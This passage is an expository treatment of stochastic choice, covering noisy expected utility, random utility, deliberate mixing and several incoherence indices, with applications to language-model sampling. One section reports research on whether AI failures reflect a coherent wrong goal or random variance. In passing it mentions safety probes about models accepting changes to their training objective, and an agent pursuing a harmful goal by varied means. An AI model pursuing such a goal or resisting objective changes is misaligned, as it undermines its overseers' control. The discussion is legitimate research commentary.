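An experimenter can mix any two gambles in exact proportions, which allows a test that isn't possible with laptops or restaurants. Under the independence axiom, mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble leaves their ranking unchanged. But the axiom does not cover how often a noisy agent chooses the gamble it ranks higher, so a noisy agent can look as if it violates the axiom.

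### How noise imitates a breach of independence

Suppose an agent faces the earlier choice between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £40, and assigns a utility of 15 to £40, 14 to £30 and 0 to nothing. The certain £30 has an expected utility of 14, and the gamble has an expected utility of 12. If the agent has logistic noise, meaning that its choices follow the softmax, then at temperature 1 it picks the £30 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%.

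Mixing both options with a three-quarters chance of nothing leaves a 25% chance of £30, worth 3.5, and a 20% chance of £40, worth 3. The gap in expected utility shrinks from 2 to 0.5, so the agent picks the chance of £30 only 62% of the time. It still ranks the options the same way, and its expected utilities satisfy the independence axiom exactly.

When asked each question once, this agent picks the certain £30 and then the 20% chance of £40 about 33% of the time. Many people make this pair of choices, which is the classic evidence against expected utility. The agent makes the opposite inconsistent pair only 7% of the time. An experimenter who expected noise to produce both kinds of inconsistency equally often would wrongly conclude that the agent violates independence.

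Mixing that gives the original gambles a weight of one quarter divides the utility gap between them by four and, if the noise is logistic, also divides the log odds of the choice by four. Smaller weights move the choice probability closer to one half but never past it, so only a reversal past one half is evidence against the ranking. For example, no expected utility ranking with the same noise on every gamble could explain an agent who picked the certain £30 88% of the time but the 25% chance of £30 only 40% of the time. An analyst who trusts the logistic formula can apply a stricter test, because 88% in the first choice implies 62% in the second. A rate of 55% would then be evidence against the formula, though still consistent with the ranking.

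A constant tremble predicts no drop at all, because the chance of a mistake does not depend on the size of the gap.

### Random expected utility

In *Random Expected Utility*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) model an agent who draws a utility function at random and picks the gamble with the highest expected utility under it. This is a random utility model in which every ranking the agent might draw satisfies the independence axiom.

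Suppose the agent draws the cautious utilities above on 88% of runs and a bolder function on the other 12%. Under the bolder function, £40 is still worth 15 but £30 is worth only 10, so the chance of £40 is worth more in both questions, by 12 to 10 and then by 3 to 2.5. The £30 option is worth more in both under the cautious utilities, so the agent picks it on 88% of runs before and after the mixing.

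Gul and Pesendorfer prove that four axioms characterise such agents. Let P(p, M) be the probability of picking gamble p from menu M, and let λ be a number between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | P(p, M) ≥ P(p, N) if N contains all of M | Adding gambles never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen (this is regularity) |
| Linearity | P(p, M) = P(λp + (1 − λ)r, λM + (1 − λ)r) | Mixing every gamble on the menu with the same gamble r leaves the choice probabilities unchanged |
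| Extremeness | P(p, M) = 0 if p is a mixture of other gambles in M | The agent never picks a gamble that is an average of others on the menu |
| Mixture continuity | Choice probabilities from λM + (1 − λ)N are continuous in λ | Small changes in the mixing proportions do not make the probabilities jump |

Linearity is the independence axiom applied to choice probabilities. A drop from 88% to 62% violates linearity, so the data rule out random expected utility, even though they fit expected utility with logistic noise.

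Extremeness also distinguishes the two models. Suppose the menu contains the certain £30, the 80% chance of £40, and a coin toss between them. Under any utility function, the coin toss is worth the average of the other two, so it is never the single best option. An agent that follows random expected utility does not pick it, except perhaps when the options tie. With logistic noise and expected utilities of 14, 12 and 13 respectively, the agent picks the coin toss 24% of the time.

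### Plainly worse gambles

A 20% chance of £30 is better than a 10% chance of £30 for anyone who prefers more money to less. One gamble *stochastically dominates* another if it offers at least as high a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a higher chance for some amount. The agent with logistic noise values these two gambles at 2.8 and 1.4, so it picks the worse one 20% of the time. It makes this mistake more often than it turns down the certain £30 for the 80% chance of £40, even though this mistake is much more obvious. The trembling agent from the previous section makes every mistake 10% of the time, including this one.

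One could require that a rational agent never pick the dominated gamble. Random expected utility meets this requirement if every utility function the agent might draw increases with money. Trembles and logistic noise violate it, but they meet the weaker requirement that the agent pick the dominated gamble less often than the better one.

The strict demand is hard to apply to a language model, since softmax sampling gives every answer a nonzero probability. It is also hard to verify. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, repeat McFadden's point that no data can distinguish a probability of zero from a tiny positive one. The weaker demand and Buchanan and Foster's monotonicity measure both allow an agent to pick the dominated gamble 49% of the time.

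A more informative test compares mistakes on dominated pairs with mistakes on other pairs that have the same utility gap. Logistic noise predicts equal mistake rates. If an agent makes far fewer mistakes on the dominated pairs, its noise probably comes from the difficulty of comparing the options, as with the laptops that differ only in colour.

### When more cautious agents appear to take more risks

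Adding noise to expected utilities causes another problem for anyone who wants to measure an agent's attitude to risk. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, consider a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. They use a standard family of utility functions,

u(m) = m^(1 − ω)/(1 − ω),

where m is an amount of money and a higher ω means more risk aversion. (At ω = 1, the function is the logarithm.) Agents with ω above about 0.19 prefer the $5. The table shows the certain amount that would be as good as the gamble for different agents, and how often each picks the gamble with logistic noise at temperature 1.

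| Risk aversion ω | Certain amount as good as the gamble | Probability of picking the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 87% |
| 0.5 | $2.80 | 25% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 22% |
| 2 | $1.11 | 33% |
| 10 | $1.01 | 48% |

An agent with ω = 2 values the gamble at barely more than the $1 it is sure to win, yet picks it more often than an agent that values it at $1.93. This happens because the formula brings the utilities of all amounts above $1 closer together as ω rises. At ω = 10, the utilities of the two options differ by only 0.1, which is small compared with the noise.

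In the noisy expected utility model, one choice rate can fit two different levels of risk aversion, and very cautious people look less cautious than they are. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this problem arises for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither dominates. Their result holds for any continuous distribution of independent, identically distributed shocks and for both families of utility functions that economists commonly use. In data from 253 people, the model gives an average risk aversion (ω) of 0.66, compared with 0.75 from a model without the problem. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates are 1.46 and 1.87, respectively.

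Adding the noise to ω instead of to the utilities avoids the problem. In the example, the agent picks the gamble whenever its ω plus the shock falls below 0.19, which becomes less likely as ω rises. With standard logistic shocks, the probability is 36% at ω = 0.75 and 14% at ω = 2. This model is a special case of random expected utility, so the agent never picks a dominated gamble, and a single such choice in the data would refute the model. An analyst can allow for slips by adding a small tremble.

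Apesteguia and Ballester show that a measure of risk aversion avoids this defect in the noisy model if the utility of the riskier option minus that of the safer one always falls as risk aversion rises. Buchanan and Foster's formula for portfolios, V = μ − βR, meets this condition because raising β always lowers V more for the option with the higher R.

### Agents that want the mixture

The economist Mark Machina suggested in 1985 that an agent may choose randomly because it prefers the resulting lottery to every option on the menu. Such an agent violates the independence axiom, under which mixing two gambles with a third in the same proportion preserves their order. Suppose an agent satisfies the axiom and ranks gamble p at least as high as gamble q. Mixing p with itself gives p, and mixing q with p gives a mixture of the two, so p ranks at least as high as any such mixture. The agent can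 therefore be indifferent to mixing but never strictly prefer it.

The converse fails. Some agents that violate independence are indifferent to mixing or dislike it.

*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) describes a cautious agent that prefers mixtures. The agent has several utility functions. For each one, it finds the certain amount of money that would be as good as the lottery, and it values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. A simpler version that compares expected utilities directly is enough to show how mixing helps.

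Suppose an agent does not know whether it would enjoy a holiday more by the sea or in the mountains. Under one utility function, the sea is worth 10 and the mountains 2, and under the other, the values are reversed. If the agent judges each option by its worst case, either holiday is worth 2. A coin toss between them has an expected utility of 6 under both functions, so the agent strictly prefers to toss. An agent that instead averaged the two functions with equal weight would value each holiday, and the coin toss, at 6.

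This preference for mixing can also break regularity. Suppose a company sells a surprise trip, which goes to the sea or the mountains with equal probability but has a 1 in 60 chance of being cancelled. If a cancelled trip is worth 0, the surprise trip is worth 5.9 under both functions. The agent always takes the surprise trip when the only alternative is the sea, since any chance of choosing the sea would lower its worst case. When the company adds the mountains to the menu, the agent can do better by tossing a coin between the sea and the mountains, which is worth 6. Adding the mountains therefore raises the probability of choosing the sea from zero to 50%.

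Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, in their model, an agent with continuous preferences that randomises for any reason other than indifference must violate regularity on some menus, so no random utility model can describe its choices. But decoys also produce violations of regularity, so these violations do not prove that an agent is hedging.

The hedging agent is otherwise coherent. It has a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, and it picks the best mixture available from each menu. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues characterise such agents with an axiom called *Rational Mixing*, which applies to the overall lottery that an agent's random choices from a menu produce. Suppose the agent could have obtained its lottery from menu 2 by mixing options on menu 1. The axiom then requires that no mixture from menu 2 dominates its lottery from menu 1, and it extends this requirement to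 longer chains of menus. The agent therefore never picks a dominated gamble from a pair, because mixing in a worse gamble could only make the lottery worse.

The model also connects random choice to the preference for certainty in the £30 example. Caution reduces the value of a gamble when the agent's utility functions disagree about it, but it does not reduce the value of a certain £30, which is worth £30 under every function. The same caution may lead an agent both to switch between gambles and to reverse its preference when a certain option becomes uncertain.

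Fudenberg and colleagues represent a taste for mixing differently. Their agent chooses the probabilities themselves, so as to maximise

Σ [u(z)p(z) − c(p(z))],

where the sum runs over the options z on the menu, u(z) is the utility of z, p(z) is the probability of picking it, and c is a cost function whose graph curves upwards. They call this *perturbed utility*. If c(p) = p ln p and there are two options whose utilities differ by 2, the best probability p for the better option satisfies ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2, which gives 88%. An agent that deliberately chooses its probabilities can therefore behave exactly like one with logistic noise.

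Fudenberg and colleagues offer two readings of the cost. The agent may be uncertain of its true utilities and randomise as a hedge against the worst case, or it may find taking care costly and accept some errors. Other cost functions break Luce's condition but preserve the order of the options. If the agent picks one option more often than another from one menu, it never picks the first less often than the second from a different menu. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that perturbed utility also satisfies regularity, so a strict incentive to randomise does not always break it. The reward in perturbed utility depends on the choice probabilities, whereas the holidaymaker cares only about the lottery over final outcomes. With costs like p ln p, the agent also picks dominated gambles some of the time, which the holidaymaker never would.

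### Do people mix on purpose?

Choice probabilities alone seldom show whether people switch on purpose, so experimenters have looked for situations in which accidental switching is unlikely. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people the same questions several times. Some repetitions were far apart, while others came in a row and participants knew in advance that the question would repeat. Someone who chooses A and then B when they know the question is the same has probably not forgotten their first answer, and their tastes are unlikely to have changed in a few seconds.

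Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) report in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* that 71% of participants gave different answers even when the same question was repeated in a row. Switching between consecutive repetitions was strongly correlated with switching between distant ones, and it occurred almost entirely in questions where neither option was clearly better. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues add that most participants said in a follow-up survey that they had varied their answers on purpose, and that the results held with unusually high stakes. Switching was also correlated with the preference for certainty, as expected under the cautious model.

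In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) repeated the experiment with new lotteries and 109 students in Rome. Each student saw ten pairs of lotteries four times in scattered order and then three times in a row. One randomly drawn decision from each phase counted for payment, so a student who answered A, B, A when a pair appeared three times in a row had in effect chosen a two-thirds chance of lottery A if that pair was drawn. The table shows how often choices differed from the student's reference choice for the same pair.

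| Type of pair | Scattered repetitions | Repetitions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.3% | 20.4% |
| Hard | 38.4% | 27.1% |
| One lottery dominates | Almost never | Almost never |

Manghi and colleagues attribute the drop between the phases to inattention and most of the remaining switching to deliberate mixing. Part of the drop may come from the design, because three answers leave less room for switching than four. Switching was also fairly stable within individuals. Students who had switched on a pair in the scattered phase switched on it in the second phase about 34% of the time, compared with 19% for students who had not.

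Agranov and Ortoleva found switching almost only in hard questions, but Manghi and colleagues found nearly as much in easy questions as in hard ones. One reason may be that Manghi and colleagues labeled questions easy or hard by how quickly and uniformly people had answered them in a pilot study. One pair they labeled easy was a choice between a 37.5% chance of 10 and a 12.5% chance of 30, which have the same expected value. They argue that people switch when the features of the lotteries conflict, for instance when the lottery with the better chance of the top prize also has the higher chance of paying nothing.

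Subjects almost never switch their choices when one option dominates the other, which is strong evidence against a constant tremble and against simple logistic noise. This doesn't show that they hedge deliberately, since random expected utility predicts the same result. It also doesn't rule out boredom or a belief that the experimenter wants variety, because subjects with either motive could vary their answers when the options are nearly equal and it makes little difference, but not when one option is plainly worse.

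Other studies have explicitly offered people a lottery. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe an experiment by Kircher and co-authors (2013) in which participants could keep 7.50 euros and leave another person nothing, choose 5 euros for each of them, or take a lottery between these two options. About a third took the lottery. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also describe a study of German university admissions by Dwenger and co-authors, in which applicants submitted several rankings of universities at once and only one, drawn at random, counted. A significant fraction submitted rankings that contradicted one another, even where they had no strategic reason to.

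Choosing an explicit lottery doesn't prove a taste for mixing either, because a noisy agent sometimes picks one by accident, like the agent above that picked the coin toss 24% of the time. Jack Adeney designed an experiment to separate three explanations of why people choose mixtures: noise, a real preference for mixing, and an inability to compare the options. He found some evidence of the last two, but noise accounted for far more of the choices. Some people probably do randomise on purpose, but how many is still disputed.

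### Whether to toss the coin again

Suppose the holidaymaker tosses the coin and it selects the sea. They now have a holiday worth 2 in the worst case, and another toss would be worth 6. They seem to have the same reason to toss again as they had to toss the first time.

Machina discussed this objection in 1989 with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she strictly prefers a fair coin toss to giving it to either of them outright. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin reminds his mother that she prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat, and demands another toss.

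Machina replies that the mother would tell Benjamin he has had his chance. She wanted each child to have a 50% chance of the treat, and handing it to Abigail completes the procedure that gave them those chances. If she had planned to toss again whenever Benjamin lost the first toss, his chance would have been 75%, which she likes less. If she let the loser demand a new toss every time, neither child would ever get the treat.

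Benjamin's argument assumes that his mother must judge the rest of her plan as if the first toss had never happened. An agent that satisfies the independence axiom can safely do this, because outcomes that could have occurred but didn't don't affect how it ranks its remaining options. The mother's preferences violate the axiom, so those outcomes do affect her ranking. Machina argues that it is wrong to make such an agent ignore risks it has already borne and then call it inconsistent.

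A different reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" may be better than "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her". If so, the mother has no reason to toss again, and her preferences satisfy expected utility. But anyone can defend the independence axiom against any counterexample by redescribing the outcomes, so this reply needs a principled limit on which differences count. Fairness is plausibly a difference that counts, since Benjamin can reasonably care whether he had a chance.

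The holidaymaker cannot appeal to fairness, because nobody else is involved and the past toss does not make the sea more enjoyable. They can still follow Machina's reply and keep to their plan because it was the best plan before the toss. But they then have to remember that they have already tossed, and go to the sea even though they would rather toss again if they considered only what lies ahead.

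## Measures of incoherence and whether they penalise randomness

Several measures are meant to summarise an agent's incoherence in a single number, but they disagree even about very simple agents. For example, three agents might each choose between A and B, B and C, and A and C. An indifferent agent values the options equally and picks each option in a pair half the time. A trembling agent ranks A above B above C and picks the better option from each pair 90% of the time. A cyclic agent always picks A over B, B over C and C over A. By classical standards, the indifferent agent is coherent, the trembling agent is coherent but makes mistakes, and the cyclic agent is clearly incoherent.

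| Measure | Indifferent agent | Trembling agent | Cyclic agent | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance share of errors | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted inverse temperature | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | No upper limit |
| Swaps index | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold index | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the threshold index agrees with the classical verdict. By variance share, the cyclic agent is perfectly coherent and the trembling agent is the least coherent. The fitted inverse temperature is the same for the indifferent and cyclic agents, and the swaps index is worst for the indifferent agent. Variance share and inverse temperature also need a standard from outside the choices. In the table, that standard ranks A above B and B above C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

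### The share of errors due to variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. They run a model many times on the same question and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Their measure, which they call *error-incoherence*, adds up both quantities over all questions:

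error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error.

A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors on every run, and a value of 1 means its average answers are correct and its errors come entirely from variation between runs.

The version based on squared distances, known as the Brier score, is the easiest to work out. For a single question with two options, the correct answer is (1, 0) and the wrong one is (0, 1). If an agent answers correctly with probability p, its average answer is (p, 1 − p). The squared bias is 2(1 − p)² and the variance is 2p(1 − p), for a total of 2(1 − p). Dividing the variance by this total leaves p, so error-incoherence on such a question equals accuracy. The trembling agent is right 90% of the time and scores 0.9. The cyclic agent always gives the same wrong answer about A and C, so it scores 0.

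The result depends on which answers count as correct. If the correct order were C, B, A, the trembling agent would score 0.1 for the same choices. The result also depends on the answer format. An indifferent agent that picks a letter scores 0.5, but one that writes "50% A, 50% B" on every run has no variance and scores 0.

With more than two options, the variance share also depends on how a model's wrong answers are distributed, which accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose two models each answer a four-option question correctly 40% of the time. If one gives the same wrong answer whenever it errs, its variance share is 0.4. If the other spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong answers, its share is 0.6.

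Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all available in the summer of 2025. The tasks included two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA, on graduate-level science, and MMLU, on general knowledge), SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and unit tests check the result, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective. The main multiple-choice results use a version of the measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probability distributions, and they report the same pattern with the Brier score. They asked Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models to state a probability for each answer, so those models could express uncertainty without varying their answers.

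Each question normally had at least 30 answers. On GPQA and MMLU, these came from ten prompts with different worked examples, each answered three times. The variance therefore includes the effects of both the examples and the sampler, and the ten prompts are, strictly speaking, ten different questions.

The most consistent result was that, on every task, the variance share was higher for questions on which a model reasoned longer or took more actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers had a higher variance share, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

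The results for model size are mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose, but this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an optimisation algorithm step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as these models grew, so the variance share increased.

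Averaging several answers reduces variance's share of the error. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias did not change. For the trembling agent, the squared bias on each pair is 0.02 and the variance is 0.18. Averaging nine answers would cut the variance to 0.02 and its share of the error from 0.9 to 0.5.

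### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

Critics object that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. It measures the share of an agent's error that comes from variance, not how often the agent errs, so a model that errs once in a million answers can score close to 1, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0. An agent that randomises for a good reason, such as the penalty taker, also scores high if the evaluator counts only one of its actions as correct.

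They also question what the results show about length. Harder tasks cause more random slips, so the variance share rises automatically unless systematic errors grow equally fast. Splitting the answers to each question by length does not fully solve this, because a short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers, whereas a long one can reach almost any of them. In that case the pattern would come from the questions and would be weak evidence about the models.

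Hägele and colleagues defend the measure by describing how different failures would look. A model that competently pursued the wrong goal would miss the target in the same way on every run, which appears as bias. They write in their summary that failures dominated by variance look more like industrial accidents. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about flawed training goals, which also cause bias, and less about a perfect optimiser with a goal nobody trained it to have. They add that language models do not optimise anything by default, and that small uncorrected deviations accumulate over a long series of actions.

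The researchers have accepted part of the criticism. They revised their summary to clarify that the measure concerns only the share of error that comes from variance, and acknowledged that the word "coherence" had suggested things they did not study.

The measure is useful for deciding how to fix errors. Asking again or averaging the answers will help if the errors are mostly variance, at least where the model's actions are reversible, but asking again will produce the same error if they are mostly bias. The measure cannot test preferences for coherence, because a preference cycle that never varies adds nothing to the variance. It isn't defined for questions of taste, since they have no correct answer from which to measure bias. When Hägele and colleagues posed safety questions without answer options, they reported only the variance of the answers.

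Variance in an agent's behaviour is also weaker evidence of harmlessness than bias is of a fault. An agent could consistently pursue a harmful goal while choosing at random between equally good ways of achieving it. This randomness counts as variance if the evaluator scores the agent's actions, but not if the evaluator scores only the outcome.

### The rationality coefficient

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants from what it does. Many of its methods assume that the agent follows a softmax in which rewards replace logits and are multiplied by b, the inverse temperature (1/T). Researchers in this field often call b the *rationality coefficient*, which makes sense if the rewards correctly describe what the agent wants. At b = 0, the agent picks uniformly at random, whatever the rewards. As b increases, it picks the best option more reliably, and a negative b means it favours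 the worst.

Suppose an analyst assigns rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C and finds the value of b that makes an agent's choices most likely. For the trembling agent, this is about 1.63. That value implies that the agent picks the better option 84% of the time between A and B or between B and C, and 96% of the time between A and C, but the true rate is 90% for every pair.

For the cyclic agent, the best-fitting value of b is 0. The agent picks the better option from two pairs, each with a reward gap of 1, and the worse option from one pair with a gap of 2, so the evidence for a positive b cancels the evidence for a negative one. Other fixed rewards give the same result, because the largest of the three gaps always equals the sum of the other two. Knowing that b = 0 is therefore not enough to distinguish an agent that always makes the same choice from each pair from one that tosses a coin.

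The indifferent agent also gets 0, but only because the analyst has assumed that it prefers A. If the analyst had given all three options the same reward, the formula would predict even splits for every value of b, so the choices would contain no information about b.

The coefficient b measures how closely choices follow a set of scores, but those scores can be incoherent. Suppose an analyst fits separate scores to each menu, as a language model's logits would require. The cyclic agent could then score A above B in one menu, B above C in another and C above A in the last. Its choices follow those scores perfectly, so the fitted b has no upper limit. An agent that scores a 10% chance of £30 above a 20% chance of £30, and always chooses accordingly, is equally "rational" by this measure.

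If the analyst also estimates the rewards from the same choices, a higher coefficient may reflect stronger preferences rather than less noise. The same ambiguity applies to the scale and the temperature in Buchanan and Foster's formula.

### Distance from the nearest ranking

Apesteguia and Ballester proposed an index in 2015 that needs neither correct answers nor scores. It starts from any ranking without ties. For each choice, one counts the options on the menu that this ranking places above the chosen one, which is the number of swaps needed to move the chosen option to the top. The *swaps index* adds up these counts, weighted by the choice probabilities, for whichever ranking gives the lowest total:

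I = min Σ P(x,S) × (number of options in S ranked above x),

where the sum runs over every menu S and every option x on it, and the minimum is over all strict rankings.

The ranking A, B, C fits the trembling agent best. The agent departs from it 10% of the time in each of the three pairs, so its index is 0.3. Every ranking contradicts at least one of the cyclic agent's three choices, and A, B, C contradicts exactly one, so that agent's index is 1. The indifferent agent departs from every ranking half the time in each pair, so its index is 1.5.

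No agent choosing from these three pairs can have an index above 1.5. Each ranking has a reverse, and every choice from a pair contradicts exactly one of the two. An agent's totals for a ranking and its reverse therefore add up to 3, so the lower total cannot exceed 1.5. The indifferent agent reaches this maximum because every ranking fits it equally well.

Any agent that picks two different options from the same menu at different times has an index above zero. Ok and Tserenjigmid consider this the wrong result for someone who values two options equally and tosses a coin. They trace the problem to the index's strict rankings, which don't allow ties or options that the agent cannot compare.

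The index also detects cycles poorly. Ok and Tserenjigmid compare two agents. One follows Luce's rule with weights of 20, 19 and 18, so it satisfies strong stochastic transitivity but chooses almost evenly. The other picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. On the three pairs, the agent that follows Luce's rule has an index of about 1.45 and the cyclic agent has 1.3, so the cyclic agent counts as more rational.

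Temperature can have the same effect. With fixed logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax sampling has an index of 0.66 at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the index is 1.02, slightly worse than that of an agent that always follows a cycle.

*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) defends the swaps index. It models people who deliberate to varying degrees and shows that, under a consistency condition, more deliberation means a lower index. It also emphasises that the index does not depend on any particular model of choice and that it identifies the ranking closest to the data, which an adviser could use to judge what is good for the agent. This is reasonable if we already believe that the agent has strict preferences and that every departure from them is a mistake. For the indifferent agent, all rankings are equally close, so the index does not help the adviser judge what is good for them.

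Ok and Tserenjigmid suggest a version that allows ties and gaps but warn that it would be much harder to compute. It would also need a penalty for ties. Without one, treating all options as tied would give every agent, including the cyclic one, an index of zero.

### Checking every threshold

Ok and Tserenjigmid's own measure starts from Fishburn's cut-off λ, which keeps an option if the agent picks it at least λ times as often as the favourite on the same menu. This turns choice probabilities into a list of acceptable options for each menu, which either fits a transitive preference relation or does not. The lists are rational, in their sense, if they satisfy three conditions:

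- An option that is acceptable on a large menu is still acceptable when other options are removed.
- An option that is acceptable in a pair with each of the others is acceptable when they are all available.
- If only A is acceptable from A and B, and only B from B and C, then only A is acceptable from A and C.

The next step is to repeat the check for every λ between 0 and 1. One agent is at least as rational as another if it passes at every threshold where the other passes. The *threshold index* is the total length of the range of λ in which the agent passes, so an agent that always passes has an index of 1.

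The agent mentioned earlier picks A over B four times in five, B over C two times in three and C over A two times in three. Suppose that when all three are available, it picks A and C 6/13 of the time each and B 1/13 of the time.

| Threshold λ | Acceptable options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/6 | Everything on every menu | Passes, with all options tied |
| Above 1/6, up to 1/4 | Both options in every pair, but only A and C from the full menu | Fails, because B is acceptable in every pair but not from the full menu |
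| Above 1/4, up to 1/2 | Only A from A and B, both options in the other pairs, A and C from the full menu | Passes, with A above B and C comparable to neither |
| Above 1/2 | Only A from A and B, only B from B and C, only C from A and C | Fails, because the preferences form a cycle |

The agent passes on two ranges of λ, of lengths 1/6 and 1/4, so its index is their sum, 5/12, or about 0.42. It passes at λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 but fails at λ = 0.2, which illustrates why Ok and Tserenjigmid do not commit to a single cut-off.

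The measure allows incomplete preferences because requiring completeness would give absurd results. A traveller who cannot choose between Paris and Rome, even with a dollar off the trip to Paris, would then count as less rational than any other agent. Under this measure, the same traveller gets the top score for rationality.

An agent that follows Luce's rule also scores 1. At any threshold λ, it rejects an option only if the menu contains another whose weight is more than 1/λ times its own. That comparison is transitive and does not depend on the rest of the menu. Softmax sampling with fixed scores therefore counts as fully rational on this measure at every temperature, unlike on the swaps index. If the agent applies Luce's rule only to options that survive an earlier selection, its score depends on that selection. The score can fall to 0, but it stays at 1 if the agent first discards dominated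 options and the weights agree with the dominance relation.

The trembling agent passes every test on pairs but not on the full menu. It picks B one ninth as often as A when choosing between the two, but only one thirteenth as often when C is also available. When λ is between these ratios, B is acceptable in both of its pairs but not in the full menu, so the index drops to 0.97.

Ok and Tserenjigmid find that when two agents have different tremble rates, each passes at some thresholds where the other fails, so they cannot be ranked across all thresholds. The index does rank them, but it does not fall steadily as trembles become more common. With three options, it reaches its lowest value, about 0.90, for an agent that picks at random 71% of the time, then rises to 1 for an agent that always picks at random. They regard this as sensible, since very frequent "mistakes" start to look like indifference.

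Because the index does not penalise randomness, an agent with cyclic preferences can score higher by choosing more randomly. An agent that follows a cycle 100% of the time scores 0, one that follows it 70% of the time scores 0.43 on the three pairs, and one that chooses evenly scores 1. Doubling the temperature of a language model that follows the cycle 70% of the time would raise its index to 0.65 without changing its preferences, so scores should be compared only at the same temperature.

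It also gives a score of 0 to anyone with even one cycle of choices that never vary. In the experiments by Tversky and his replicators, 9 of 26 people scored 1 and three scored below 0.2. Ok and Tserenjigmid also analysed a larger experiment by Feldman and Rehbeck, in which 144 people made choices from 79 pairs. Only one person scored 1, while 122 scored 0, most of whom tended to choose without randomising. Because someone with one unvarying cycle gets the same score as someone whose every choice belongs to one, the swaps index is more informative about people who rarely randomise.

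Deliberate randomisation can also bring the score down to 0. The cautious holidaymaker always chooses the surprise trip when it is paired with either the sea or the mountains, but tosses a coin between the sea and the mountains when all three are available. At every threshold, the surprise trip is acceptable in both pairs and unacceptable from the full menu. The holidaymaker ranks lotteries, but the method tests for a ranking of the options themselves. Ok and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that, for this reason, models of deliberate randomisation may or may not count as rational.

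### Whether it is rational to redraw one's ranking

Random utility models are the most disputed case. Many economists treat them as the natural extension of rational choice, because each choice is the best one according to some coherent ranking. On this view, one could measure irrationality by the distance between an agent's choices and the nearest random utility model. Ok and Tserenjigmid object that this measure assumes without justification that every random utility model is rational.

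Their counterexample is a politician who tosses a coin to decide whether to be a republican or a socialist. One day he argues for a ban on all abortions, and the next for a large budget for federally funded abortion clinics. They object to his taking opposite sides of the same issue because of a coin, but see nothing irrational in a politician who is a republican on half the issues and a socialist on the other half.

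Suppose he can make a republican, a moderate or a socialist statement. As a republican he ranks them in that order, and as a socialist in the reverse order. In every pair, he picks each statement half the time, like an indifferent agent. But when all three are available, he never picks the moderate one. At every threshold, the moderate statement is acceptable in both pairs that include it and unacceptable from the full menu, so he scores 0, like the cyclic agent. A researcher who tested him only on pairs would score him 1.

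If a biased coin makes him a republican 80% of the time, his score rises to 0.75, because he passes at every threshold above 0.25. More generally, Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that an agent that switches between two rankings with fixed odds scores 1 if the rankings never put any three options in exactly opposite orders. For example, an agent that switches between A-B-C and B-A-C is fully rational by their measure.

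The strongest reply is that people often have good reasons to rank options differently on different occasions. A commuter who prefers the bus on dry days and the car on wet days is sensible. Yet when a blue bus is added alongside the red one, this commuter takes each bus only half as often as the car, while still choosing evenly between any two of the three options. At thresholds above one half, each bus is therefore acceptable in every pair but unacceptable from the full menu, so the commuter scores only 0.5.

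Ok and Tserenjigmid designed their method to work without information about where the randomness comes from, and they accept that someone who has that information may want a finer measure. The weather explains why the commuter's ranking changes. If we described the options as "bus in the rain" and "bus in the dry", the commuter would have one stable ranking and no randomness would remain. The politician's coin gives him no reason to change his mind about abortion, so redescribing his options in this way would not make his statements any more consistent.

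Choice probabilities alone cannot show whether choices vary because of a coin or because of the weather, so the verdict depends on what changes between choices. When a language model answers the same prompt repeatedly, almost nothing changes except the sampler's random draws. If its answers look like the politician's, changing circumstances cannot explain them, and defending them as rational would require some other reason for the model to randomise.

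## How to test whether noise explains inconsistent choices

An agent can choose A over B, B over C and C over A because it makes mistakes, because its ranking keeps changing or because its preferences are cyclic. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to ask each question many times under fixed conditions and work out which explanations the choice probabilities rule out.

### Why one answer per pair is not enough

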